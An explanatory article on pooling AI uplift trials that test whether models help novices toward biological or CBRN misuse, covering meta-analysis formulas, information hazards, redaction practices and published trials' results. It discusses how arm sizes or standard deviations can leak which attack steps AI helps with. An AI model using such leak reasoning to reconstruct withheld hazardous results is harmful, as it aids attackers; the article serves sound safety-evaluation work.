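# Pooling AI uplift trials when task details and data are withheld for security

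## What uplift trials measure and what is needed to combine them

An AI uplift trial measures uplift, the improvement in people's performance on a task caused by access to an AI system. Researchers split participants into groups, usually at random, give one group the AI system and the other lesser tools, and compare the groups' performance. Some trials concern ordinary work such as programming or legal research. Others are meant to assess whether AI would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Because no one can test that directly, researchers use safer tasks as proxies.

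Misuse trials inform decisions about whether and how to release a model. Most are small, so a dependable answer requires several trials. The standard statistical method for combining their results is meta-analysis, which requires details such as who took part, what they had to do, and how many succeeded. Developers and governments often withhold those details because they fear that describing the task or the results would help malicious readers.

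### The parts of a trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a full uplift trial, which randomized 153 people with little laboratory experience to two arms, or comparison groups. The 77 people in the AI arm could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The 76 in the control arm had the internet with AI tools blocked. The outcome was whether a participant completed a sequence of laboratory tasks within eight weeks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

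Uplift is measured against a comparator, which is whatever the control arm may use. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running such trials. They described control arms with access to basic internet search, other software or even human experts. Results reported as uplift can therefore estimate different things. A trial against the internet alone estimates what AI adds to a world without it, while a trial against last year's model estimates what the new release adds, which will usually be much less.

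A post published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how the need for uplift trials arose, from the perspective of someone who helped run the Hong trial. Companies used to be able to cite benchmarks on which their models did worse than biology experts as some evidence of low risk. Then OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat than uplift trials, but a score like that doesn't show whether a novice can turn the model's knowledge into working results at a bench, which an uplift trial tests. Paskov and colleagues note further reasons for evaluating models: the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, state laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly, and developers have promised to tie safeguards to evaluation results.

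### Why one trial rarely settles the matter

The 16 trials that came up in those interviews ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, or about 55 per arm. That is enough if success is common and the AI arm succeeds far more often than the control arm, but in misuse trials success is often rare. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on their main outcome, but got 5 successes out of 76 in the control arm and 4 out of 77 in the AI arm. They calculate that with so few successes the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, meaning about a 36% chance of finding an effect of that size if it existed. Researchers normally aim for 80% or 90% power.

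Given the control arm's observed success rate, the formulas below imply that the trial would have needed roughly 340 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. That is more than four times the size of a study that, according to the METR post, cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Few organizations seem likely to pay for a trial that large. Five trials the size of the one Hong and colleagues ran would together include enough people, provided their results can be combined.

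Chapter 10 of the *Cochrane Handbook*, the standard manual for reviews of medical evidence, lists greater precision as the first benefit of meta-analysis (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026). Pooling also lets a reviewer examine whether the effect holds across different participants and settings, and whether two trials that seem to conflict really do. Writing about policy, Paskov and colleagues similarly conclude that decisions should rest on several studies with complementary designs, because no single uplift trial can settle whether a system is safe.

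### From one trial to a pooled estimate

The first step in pooling is to reduce each trial to an effect size and a standard error. The effect size measures the difference between the trial's arms, and the standard error measures how far that estimate is likely to be from the true value because of chance.

For a yes/no outcome the usual effect size is the risk ratio (RR), the success rate in the AI arm divided by the rate in the control arm. ("Risk" is a leftover from medicine; here it means the chance of success.) If *a* of *n*₁ people succeed in the AI arm and *c* of *n*₂ in the control arm, then

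ln RR = ln[(*a*/*n*₁) / (*c*/*n*₂)]

SE(ln RR) = √(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*c* − 1/*n*₂)

The logarithm is used because ratios are not symmetric around 1, the value for no effect. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) point out in *Chapter 6* of the handbook that a halving and a doubling should cancel, yet 0.5 and 2 average to 1.25. Their logarithms average to zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. The standard error formula also shows why rare success is a problem. When *a* and *c* are 4 and 5, the terms 1/*a* and 1/*c* are much larger than the others, so adding participants who all fail barely helps.

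Many uplift trials give participants a score instead. If the trials use different scoring scales, a pooler can divide the difference in means by the spread of the scores, which gives the standardized mean difference (SMD). The version in Cochrane's own software includes a small-sample correction:

SMD = [(*m*₁ − *m*₂) / *s*] × [1 − 3/(4*N* − 9)]

SE(SMD) = √( *N*/(*n*₁*n*₂) + SMD²/(2(*N* − 3.94)) )

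Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the mean scores, *N* is the total number of participants, and *s* is the standard deviation pooled over both arms. If all scores are above zero, the ratio of mean scores is another option. Like the risk ratio, it goes into the analysis as a logarithm, and its standard error also depends on the standard deviations.

The pooled estimate is then a weighted average. Write *Y* for each trial's effect size (on the log scale, for ratios) and give each trial the weight *w* = 1/SE², so that precise trials count for more:

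*M* = Σ*wY* / Σ*w*

SE(*M*) = 1/√Σ*w*

Among weighted averages this one has the smallest standard error, if all the trials estimate the same effect.

Here are three invented trials, all comparing AI plus the internet with the internet alone.

| Trial | AI arm | Control arm | RR (95% interval) | ln RR | SE | Weight | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 2.00 (0.83 to 4.81) | 0.693 | 0.447 | 5.0 | 0.12 |
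| B | 18 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 1.80 (0.91 to 3.57) | 0.588 | 0.350 | 8.2 | 0.09 |
| C | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.50 (0.92 to 2.46) | 0.405 | 0.252 | 15.8 | 0.11 |

The weights add up to 29.0, and the weighted sum of the log ratios is 14.68. Dividing the sum by the total weight gives a pooled log ratio of 0.507, with a standard error of 0.186. This converts to a risk ratio of 1.66, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 2.39 and a P value of about 0.006. Trial C supplies a little over half the weight.

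### Counting significant results

The pooled data suggest that the AI increases the success rate by about two thirds. If the three teams had published only whether the AI made a statistically significant difference, all three would have reported "no significant difference", and a reader would very likely have concluded that the AI has little effect.

Tallying significant results like this is called vote counting, and people tend to use it when they lack the data for a better method. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call it "unacceptable" in *Chapter 12* of the handbook. It treats a trial too small to detect an effect as a trial that found none. Adding more trials does not fix this and usually makes it worse. Suppose an effect is real, each trial has 36% power (the figure from Hong and colleagues), and the rule is to declare an effect when a majority of results are significant. The rule is then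 right about 30% of the time with three trials, but only about 17% of the time with eleven, because the share of significant results tends to get closer to 36% as trials are added, and 36% is less than half.

A defensible version counts only the direction of each result and ignores significance. If the AI had no effect, each trial would be about equally likely to favour either arm, so a sign test applies. But the test has little power. All three invented trials favour the AI arm, which would happen by chance 1 time in 8 if the AI had no effect. Even with a one-sided test, it takes five trials, all favouring the AI arm, to get below the conventional 5%, and the result still doesn't show how large the uplift is.

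### When the trials disagree

The calculation so far assumed that A, B and C all estimate one true effect, which is hard to believe for uplift trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with the internet alone, whereas Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on their main laboratory outcome. The tasks and measures of success differ so much that chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap.

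Real variation in the effect between trials is called heterogeneity. The first step in measuring it is to add up how far the trials lie from the pooled estimate:

*Q* = Σ*w*(*Y* − *M*)²

With *k* trials and nothing but chance at work, *Q* comes out at around *k* − 1. Any excess over that suggests heterogeneity. One common summary, *I*², is the share of the observed variation that chance does not explain:

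*I*² = [*Q* − (*k* − 1)] / *Q*

The variance of the true effects themselves is tau squared (τ²). Its simplest estimate is

τ² = [*Q* − (*k* − 1)] / [Σ*w* − Σ*w*²/Σ*w*]

and both quantities are set to zero if they come out negative. (Deeks and colleagues note that other estimators of τ² perform better, but they need the same inputs.) A random-effects model then replaces each weight with 1/(SE² + τ²) and repeats the averaging. The weights become more equal, the interval gets wider, and the result now describes the average of a spread of effects.

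In the invented example *Q* is 0.39, well below 2, so τ² is zero and the random-effects estimate equals the fixed-effect one. Suppose instead that trial C's control arm had an older AI model rather than the internet alone, and that 30 of its 100 members succeeded, the same as in the AI arm. Trial C's risk ratio would drop to 1.00. *Q* would rise to 3.25, *I*² to 38% and τ² to 0.067, and the random-effects estimate would be 1.38, with an interval from 0.87 to 2.19. That interval includes 1, so the pooled result would no longer clearly show uplift, although the new AI is exactly as useful as before. A pooler who knew about the comparator would set trial C aside because it answers a different question, and would pool A with B, which gives 1.87 (1.09 to 3.21). A pooler who did not know would see little sign of the problem in the statistics. A formal test on *Q* gives a P value of 0.20, and an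 *I*² of 38% falls where "might not be important" overlaps with "moderate" in the rough guide in Deeks and colleagues.

Someone deciding about the next model or the next task wants to know the range of effects to expect there, and the interval around an average does not supply it. That is the job of the prediction interval:

*M* ± *t* × √(τ² + SE(*M*)²)

where *t* comes from the *t* distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. For the altered example it runs from 0.30 to 6.2, so the next trial's true effect could be anything from a large hindrance to a sixfold benefit. Most of that width comes from having only three trials, for which *t* is 4.30 instead of the familiar 1.96. Deeks and colleagues recommend prediction intervals for about five trials or more. With two or three trials they consider τ² itself poorly estimated, and advise comparing methods, because the ordinary interval for the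 average tends to be too narrow and the usual correction can make it far too wide. By the same token, the τ² of zero in the original example is weak evidence that the three trials really agree.

The inverse-variance method relies on approximations that break down when successes are few, which matters a good deal for misuse trials. If nobody succeeds in one arm, the log risk ratio is undefined, and the usual correction, adding 0.5 to each arm's counts of successes and failures, biases the estimate toward no effect. If nobody succeeds in either arm, the trial provides no information about the ratio. Better methods, such as logistic regression, need the number of successes and failures in each arm. For a trial with four or five successes, these counts are therefore more useful than a published ratio and its standard error.

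### What individual records add

The example uses only twelve numbers, the counts of successes and participants in each arm of three two-arm trials. Such counts are aggregate data, as are means and standard deviations. The alternative is individual participant data (IPD), which has one record for each person, giving their arm, outcomes and background. *Meta-analysis of individual participant data*, a guide in the medical journal *BMJ*, describes two ways to use IPD. An analyst can put all the records into a single model, or can first reduce each trial to an effect size and standard error and then pool those as above. In the two-step method, the first step could in principle be run wherever the records are stored, and federated analysis makes use of this.

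Individual participant data (IPD) has four advantages for pooling uplift trials, drawn from the longer list in Tierney, Stewart and Clarke (2024), Chapter 26 of the Cochrane Handbook. The first is a common definition of success. Hong and colleagues recorded both full completion of each task and an easier milestone. If another trial counted only something like that milestone, individual records would let the analyst recount success by the same definition, which published totals might not allow. The second is that the analyst can adjust for covariates, such as prior laboratory experience, which removes some of the ordinary variation between people and so tends to shrink the standard error.

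A trial's result can also depend on which participants are excluded from the analysis. In the Hong trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. On one task, counting them as failures gives a P value of 0.059, while leaving them out gives 0.025, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold. Both analyses are defensible. The first estimates the effect of being given the AI. The second tries to estimate the effect of sticking with it, but loses some of the protection of randomization because the people who stay may differ between the arms. A meta-analysis should use the same approach for every trial, which the pooler can ensure with individual participant data (IPD).

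The last gain is finding out who benefits, which for misuse may matter more than the average effect. Suppose AI helps complete beginners a lot and experienced people hardly at all, and every trial recruits half of each. The trials will report similar averages, so comparing them cannot reveal the pattern, however many trials there are. Deeks and colleagues warn that a relationship across trial averages can even be the opposite of the relationship within every trial. Comparing participants within each trial avoids these problems but requires many participants. Hong and colleagues tested whether prior biology experience changed the effect on one task and found no sign that it did (P = 0.27), but a trial of 153 people could easily miss such a difference. Combining the records of several trials gives that test more power.

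Cochrane's *Meta-analysis using individual participant data or summary aggregate data*, a review of medical studies that had compared the two approaches, found that they led to similar conclusions four times out of five. Aggregate data will therefore often be enough to estimate the average effect. Reviews of treatments that use individual participant data (IPD) also typically take at least two years, according to Tierney and colleagues, and four new frontier models came out while the Hong trial was running. A pooled result that takes two years to produce may describe models that few people still use.

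### What a pooler needs from each trial

- The number of people randomized to each arm, and either the number who succeeded or the mean and standard deviation of their scores. An effect size with its standard error is second best.
- The name of the effect measure, since a risk ratio, an odds ratio and a ratio of mean scores are different quantities.
- What each arm had: which model, with or without its safeguards, and which comparator.
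- Who took part, how long they had, and what counted as success, in enough detail to judge whether two trials ask the same question.
- How many people the analysis left out after randomization, from which arm and why.
- Whether any participants also appear in another result. A developer that tests two models against one control arm has two effect sizes but only one set of controls, and counting those controls twice makes the pooled estimate look more precise than it is.
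- Individual records, if the aim is to learn who benefits or to apply one definition of success across trials.

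## Why trial details are withheld, and which of them are dangerous

Many trials are published without some of the details on that list. The most discussed reason is security, which applies to some details far more than to others. Details are also withheld for commercial, contractual and privacy reasons, each of which calls for a different kind of protection.

### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave the standard definition of an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the types Bostrom described apply to uplift trials. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to encourage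 an attempt. An attention hazard can exist even when all the facts are public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and experts shorten that search when they openly discuss which ways worry them most.

This has apparently happened before. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. Japan took the international repudiation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and al-Qaeda started a bioterror programme after seeing how much bioterrorism worried the United States.

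Lewis and colleagues also point out that the same fact can be harmless or hazardous depending on who might use it. Publishing something easy to discover adds little risk if the likely adversaries are a few sophisticated groups, because they probably know it already. But if the adversaries are numerous and unskilled, most of them may be unable to reach even an easy insight alone. Biological misuse trials are often about novices, so "any expert knows this" is a weak argument for publishing a trial detail.

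Most harmful projects require several pieces of information. Lewis and colleagues suggest that each piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown, and that the piece hardest to find is the most hazardous. That piece might be practical know-how rather than an experimental result.

### The case for redaction

A misuse trial is informative only if its tasks resemble steps an attacker would have to take. The team designing it, usually with help from specialists, has to decide which routes a novice could plausibly take and which steps are likely to stop them. Anyone who reads the full protocol learns those judgements, which would save an attacker time and aren't in textbooks, even if every technique in the protocol is.

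Task-level results also show which steps the AI helps with. If the AI arm does far better on two of a trial's six steps, a reader who knows what the steps are learns where to rely on the AI and where to look for other help, such as an experienced accomplice. By the reasoning of Lewis and colleagues, this matters most if the AI supplies the hardest piece.

Details that could each pass a security review may be dangerous in combination. One document might give the scientific field, another the success rate, and a third the time allowed and the equipment provided. No reviewer can check a document against everything already public, let alone what other teams will publish later, and nobody can take a publication back. Lewis and colleagues add that a detail can become more hazardous with time, for instance if it depends on a technique that is about to get much cheaper. They treat uncertainty about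 a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating it usually does more damage than overestimating it. So a reviewer who holds back a borderline detail may be acting sensibly even if most such details are harmless.

Withholding details can also slow defensive research and let errors persist. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. With the journal's agreement, they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely limited the number of groups that could work on countermeasures. When other laboratories did receive strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. A mistaken result from a redacted uplift trial could go uncorrected for longer, because few people have the resources to repeat the trial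 and the model may no longer be available when they try.

### Motives other than misuse

Bostrom lists the loss of intellectual property as a separate hazard, in which a company is harmed and a competitor benefits. A rival would value a set of tasks that took specialists months to write, or a technique for getting better answers out of a model. An ordinary confidentiality agreement can deal with this, and the people who sign it don't need a security clearance.

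Contracts may also keep researchers from publishing if they depend on a developer for money or model access. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues caution that researchers cannot always negotiate that guarantee.

Test items need protection for a different reason. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer from memory. People can also look up the answers. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. The team stopped collecting data on one benchmark early and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other. It had also given every benchmark a code name to make cheating harder. Unlike dangerous protocols, test items can be released once the test is retired.

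Participants are also entitled to privacy, even when the task is harmless. Hong and colleagues gave each person a random identifier for data collection and a pseudonym in the laboratory. Privacy was harder to protect in the Zhang trial, because one of its two cohorts had only ten people, from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. Most of the people who did the written tasks were staff working in person. If the data listed each person's field next to their scores, a colleague could probably identify the only philosopher.

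Outsiders often can't tell which of these motives lies behind an omission. Scale AI, which ran the Zhang trial with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, listed its precautions together in its public summary: it kept the work digital, used no real biological materials, and protected participant privacy and the confidentiality of the benchmarks. Keeping the benchmarks confidential could serve security, preserve their value as tests, or both.

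### Sixteen practitioners on what goes unreported

Published papers are a poor guide to what researchers leave out, which is one reason Paskov and colleagues interviewed the people who run trials. A Google Scholar search for work dated from January 2023 to June 2025 found 106 articles, 10 of which met their criteria. They contacted those papers' lead or corresponding authors, people who had published other trials the team knew about, and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon, whose system cards (public reports on new models) mentioned uplift trials. They asked interviewees to suggest others. Of the 53 people they approached, 16 agreed to interviews, which took place in July and August 2025. Two members of the team coded each transcript independently, and the team then grouped the findings into nine challenges and nine possible solutions.

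The interviews covered 16 trials. Nine were published, four were under review, and the practitioners did not expect the other three to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Six of the 16 were about biology, and seven were at least partly about worst-case misuse.

Three out of 16 is nearly a fifth, and the share among developers' own trials could well be higher. The search began with published papers, which favours people who publish. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit more, and Paskov and colleagues think limits on what company staff may disclose are the likely reason. They also report "proprietary or security" as a single category, so the count doesn't show how many of the three trials anyone considered dangerous. (Missing trials can bias a pooled estimate too, but that is a separate problem from redaction.)

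Documentation is one of the nine challenges. One interviewee complained that it is often unclear from model cards whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked through a long planning exercise. Anyone pooling trials needs both facts, and neither seems likely to help an attacker. Paskov and colleagues attribute the gaps to the youth of the field as well as to security and commercial limits. They class documentation as a familiar problem of randomized trials for which standard remedies still largely work.

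The reported solution has two parts, both of which allow some details to stay secret. An advisory board with relevant expertise, such as national security advisers for a bioterrorism trial, would judge which details are hazardous. Tiered access would then give different audiences different amounts of detail, so a team would no longer have to either publish a detail or hide it from everyone.

The Hong trial had a board of this kind. Experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorized it, and the paper includes arm sizes, success counts and results for each task. This is a useful precedent, but only one case. Hong is also an author of the Paskov paper, two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, and the main result showed no significant uplift, which is presumably easier to clear for release. The Zhang trial is better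 evidence on whether alarming results can be released. Zhang and colleagues describe their finding as an attention hazard, but they published the aggregate results, without operational detail, because they thought that concealing the finding would hold back the development of safeguards.

### Does danger explain the gaps?

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research organization Epoch AI think security explains only some of the omissions. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), they reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies and found that many omitted details were important to readers but unlikely to be hazardous. Their main example is Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic measured total uplift as a multiple of the internet-only score and set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. The internet-only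 score was 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which is impossible to reach if scores stop at 100%. The system card did not give the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg also mention companies that don't explain how hard they tried to draw out a model's abilities, or whether the people trying to provoke harmful answers were experts.

They accept that some of the secrecy is probably justified, but they suspect that incentives matter too. A worrying result can oblige a company to add costly safeguards, which gives it a reason to test or report too little. Bostrom notes more generally that policies to restrict information have often served special interests.

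The examples show that hazard can't be the only reason for the gaps, but they don't establish the other reasons. A team that was in a hurry, or that didn't expect anyone to pool its results, would leave out the same things. Anthropic is also an awkward example of underreporting because, by Ho and Berg's own account, it reported more about its biological evaluations than any of the other companies, and it tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

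The best reply to Ho and Berg is that a detail's hazard can depend on the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the Hong trial, relies on this idea in its March 2025 guidance, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The guidance sorts information into tiers that are public, shared within trusted networks, or private. It flags several kinds of information, including the models tested, example tasks and headline findings, because the right tier may change with the outcome. For example, naming the model is normally good practice, but not if the evaluation has exposed a serious weakness that someone could exploit.

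If a company publishes such details only when the result is reassuring, readers will soon learn that withheld details mean a worrying result. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden thing is valuable. The company can avoid this by withholding the same details every time, but then its secrecy about harmless trials will seem pointless to outsiders.

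That is a good reason to withhold a finding or a model's name, but not the range of a score, which is fixed and known to the team before anyone takes part. It also conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's own guidance, under which public reports should describe the participants' expertise and explain how evaluators calculated their results, in enough detail for readers to assess them critically. That would make two of Ho and Berg's three examples public. The third, the effort put into drawing out the model's abilities, belongs in the middle tier, although the Forum notes that many experts would publish it and suggests that a company could at least give the number of hours spent.

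The same guidance keeps the detailed methods of uplift trials within trusted networks or fully private. The danger of disclosure is therefore a credible explanation when a report omits its protocol, but a poor explanation when it omits the score range or a description of the participants.

### Hazard against need, item by item

The table below shows how a pooler would use each item and what could go wrong if it were public. The ratings are judgements that assume a misuse trial whose general subject is already known. They draw on the Forum's tiers for the items those tiers cover, and on the reasoning of Lewis and colleagues for the rest.

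| Item | Use in pooling | Misuse hazard | Privacy risk | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task protocol | Judging whether two trials ask the same question | High: can point to a viable route | Negligible | Medium to high: costly to write, and reusable while secret |
| Scoring rubric | Checking what counts as success; converting between scales | High for a list of correct steps; very low for the score range and pass mark | Negligible | Medium to high: a leak spoils the test |
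| Transcripts of AI use | Checking how people used the AI; rarely needed for the average effect | High: may contain working prompts and hazardous answers | High: people reveal themselves in free text | High: can expose failures of a model's safeguards |
| Task-level results | Pooling similar tasks with each other | Medium to high if the tasks are named; low if they are not | Low, unless very few people did a task | Medium: shows a model's strengths and weaknesses |
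| Arm sizes | Standard errors and weights; success rates | Very low, with the exceptions below | Very low | Low: hints at the budget |
| Means and standard deviations | Effect sizes and standard errors | Low for a whole trial, but depends on the result | Low, except in tiny arms | Low to medium: a bad result can embarrass the developer |
| Participant scores | Applying one definition of success; consistent rules for dropouts | Low for total scores; higher for step-by-step records | Medium, even without names | Low to medium |
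| Background characteristics | Finding out who benefits; adjusting for experience | Low to medium: may show what kind of novice the AI helps most | High in combination, especially in small trials | Low |

The summary figures behind a pooled average are among the least hazardous things a trial produces. Success counts, which are not in the table, carry about the same risk as means. Transcripts, by contrast, are risky in all three ways, but a pooler can usually do without them, so withholding them does little harm to the pooled analysis.

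The task protocol is the main source of conflict because it is both the best evidence of whether two trials are comparable and one of the most dangerous items to release. A team can help by giving the general field, the format, the hours allowed and a broad account of what counted as success, without describing any step. It can also release the rubric's range of scores and pass mark without revealing the correct answers.

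Removing task names works less well. It makes task-level results much safer, but a pooler then can't match tasks across trials. The results would still show how much the effect varies within a trial.

### Are arm sizes and variances harmless?

Arm sizes and standard deviations are generally safe to publish, though there are exceptions. Someone who learns that a trial had 60 people in each arm and a standard deviation of 14 points is no closer to making a weapon. Lewis and colleagues call information high risk only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that is already widely available, and these numbers don't. The Forum's tiers don't mention arm sizes, but under them public reports should discuss statistical power, which readers can't check without knowing the arm sizes.

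The clearest arises in trials where people must pass one task before they can try the next, as was true of some tasks in the Hong trial. Imagine a trial that reports no results at all, only the number of people who attempted each task:

| Arm | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 80 | 62 | 50 | 9 |
| Control | 80 | 60 | 21 | 8 |

If everyone who passes a task goes on to the next, the number of people attempting each task reveals the results of the one before. Of those who attempted task 2, 50 out of 62 passed with AI and 21 out of 60 passed without it, so task 2 is where the AI helps. Most people in both arms failed task 3. Anyone who knows what the tasks were can therefore tell from the table which step to use AI for and which step is hardest. The solution is to publish only the number randomized to each arm, here 80 and 80, which is the sample size a pooler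 needs anyway.

Variances can leak results as well. If the outcome is yes or no and a proportion *p* of people succeed, the standard deviation is

SD = √(*p*(1 − *p*))

A standard deviation of 0.25 therefore means the success rate is either 6.7% or 93.3%, and for a hard task it is easy to guess which. So publishing the standard deviation largely reveals the success rate, even if the team withholds it.

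Score statistics can reveal information in a similar way. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation for a mean of *m* is √(*m*(100 − *m*)). Suppose the AI arm has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 40, which is the maximum for that mean. Then a fifth of the arm scored 100 and everyone else scored 0. A reader who saw only the mean might assume that the whole group made a little progress. If experts had believed the task was beyond novices, adding the standard deviation would reveal that some novices can complete it, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. Even if the mean is withheld, a standard deviation of 40 shows that it lies between 20 and 80.

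Very small trial arms create a privacy problem instead. If an arm has only two people, a reader can work out both scores from the mean and standard deviation.

The size of a trial could also attract attention. A developer that normally tests 20 people but recruits 500 for one kind of task has shown what it is worried about. This seems a minor concern, because developers already say in their system cards that they test whether their models help with biological weapons.

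In the misuse examples, the leaked information is how well people did or where they got stuck, and where they got stuck is useful only to someone who also knows the task. Overall performance is less sensitive. The Forum recommends that public reports state how participants performed, since this would probably not increase the risk. For most trials, then, developers can publish the number randomized to each arm and the overall standard deviations as long as they keep the task description general. If a developer has good reason to hide the result, it has to hide the standard deviations too.

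## What the published uplift trials disclose and omit

Published reports of misuse trials omit many of the details needed to pool their results. Some teams have published the number of successes in each arm, others have published only their conclusion that the AI gave no material uplift, and Meta has published little more than the fact that it ran a trial.

### The early trials

The first widely cited trials, both from 2024, studied biological attacks only on paper. RAND, a US research organization, randomly assigned small teams to plan an attack with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists RAND's sample as 15 teams and its P value as 0.64. RAND tested two models, both from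 the summer of 2023. Plans scored slightly lower with one model, and slightly higher with the other, than with the internet alone. The models still had their ordinary safeguards, so some participants lost time to refusals.

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and compared GPT-4 plus the internet with the internet alone. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was significant after a correction for multiple tests, so a tally of significant results would score the trial as a zero, although all four differences favour the AI. (They are not four independent pieces of evidence, since the same people supplied both the accuracy and the completeness scores.)

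A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested AI uplift in a real laboratory in 2025, with five novices in each arm. The results tended to favour the AI arm, but a trial of that size can detect only very large effects. If four of five novices had succeeded with AI and one of five without it, Fisher's exact test would still give a two-sided P value of 0.21. The trial is best read as a pilot, though a meta-analyst could still pool its pass/fail counts.

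### The trials of 2025 and 2026

The Hong trial, run by the research organization Active Site, was the largest public trial of its kind when it appeared in February 2026. On the main outcome, 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 without. Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The Zhang trial, published the same month, had 57 participants and reported a headline ratio of 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

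Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues describe, is several times larger than either. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The participants had a little relevant education but were not experts, and each wrote a plan for an attack in one of the four domains. One group had only the internet, another had the AI model from the start, and the third wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. Experts who did not know which plans involved AI scored each one for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

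Amazon had defined uplift as "material" if, on at least one measure, the AI produced a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale, both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only uplift in the radiological domain met this definition. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model. Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer exceeded the thresholds, but they give no figures for the retest.

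In 2024, Anthropic compared 30 experts across three arms in a trial of Claude 3 and found no significant uplift. In 2025, it asked novices to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with 8 to 10 people in each arm. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic also ran a laboratory study with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift. Later trials recruited people with PhD-level training in biology. Claude Opus 4.5 raised their scores on a virology task by a factor of 1.97. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 experts, the average score was 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone.

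Two other developers describe trials in the documents that accompany their models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a trial in which ten people used Beam, the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify), and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Participants had five hours, and Reflection judged that neither model gave material uplift. Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions a trial with novices but gives no results or numbers.

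| Trial | Task, in general terms | Comparator | Participants | Main published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Written attack plans | Internet alone | 15 teams in all | No significant difference (P = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Questions on biological threats | Internet alone | 50 experts and 50 students | Gains of 0.25 to 0.88 points out of 10, not significant after correction |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | Laboratory work | No AI | 5 novices per arm | Leaned towards the AI arm |
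| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Written acquisition plans | Internet alone | 8 to 10 novices per arm | 2.53 times the control score |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Virology task | Internet alone | PhD-level biologists | 1.97 times the control score |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Laboratory work | Internet alone | 77 novices with AI, 76 without | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Biology questions and programming on a computer | Internet alone | 57 novices, 10 of them in both arms | Ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
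| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Virology and attack-scenario protocols | Internet alone | 33 PhD-level biologists in all | Average score 0.64 against 0.37 |
| Gupta and colleagues (Amazon), 2026 | Written attack plans in four domains | Internet alone | 35 to 49 non-experts per group in each domain | Material uplift in one domain of four |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | Biological misuse | Another AI model | 10 per arm | Neither model judged to give material uplift |
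| Meta, Llama 4, 2025 | Not published | Not published | Novices, number not published | Not published |

Only a few of these rows contain both an effect size and a measure of its uncertainty, and even those need care.

### What counts as one observation

The basic standard error formulas assume that each person contributes one result. The main outcome of the Hong trial meets this assumption because each of the 153 people either completed the core tasks or did not. In RAND's trial the unit is the team, so the sample size is 15 regardless of how many people were on each team.

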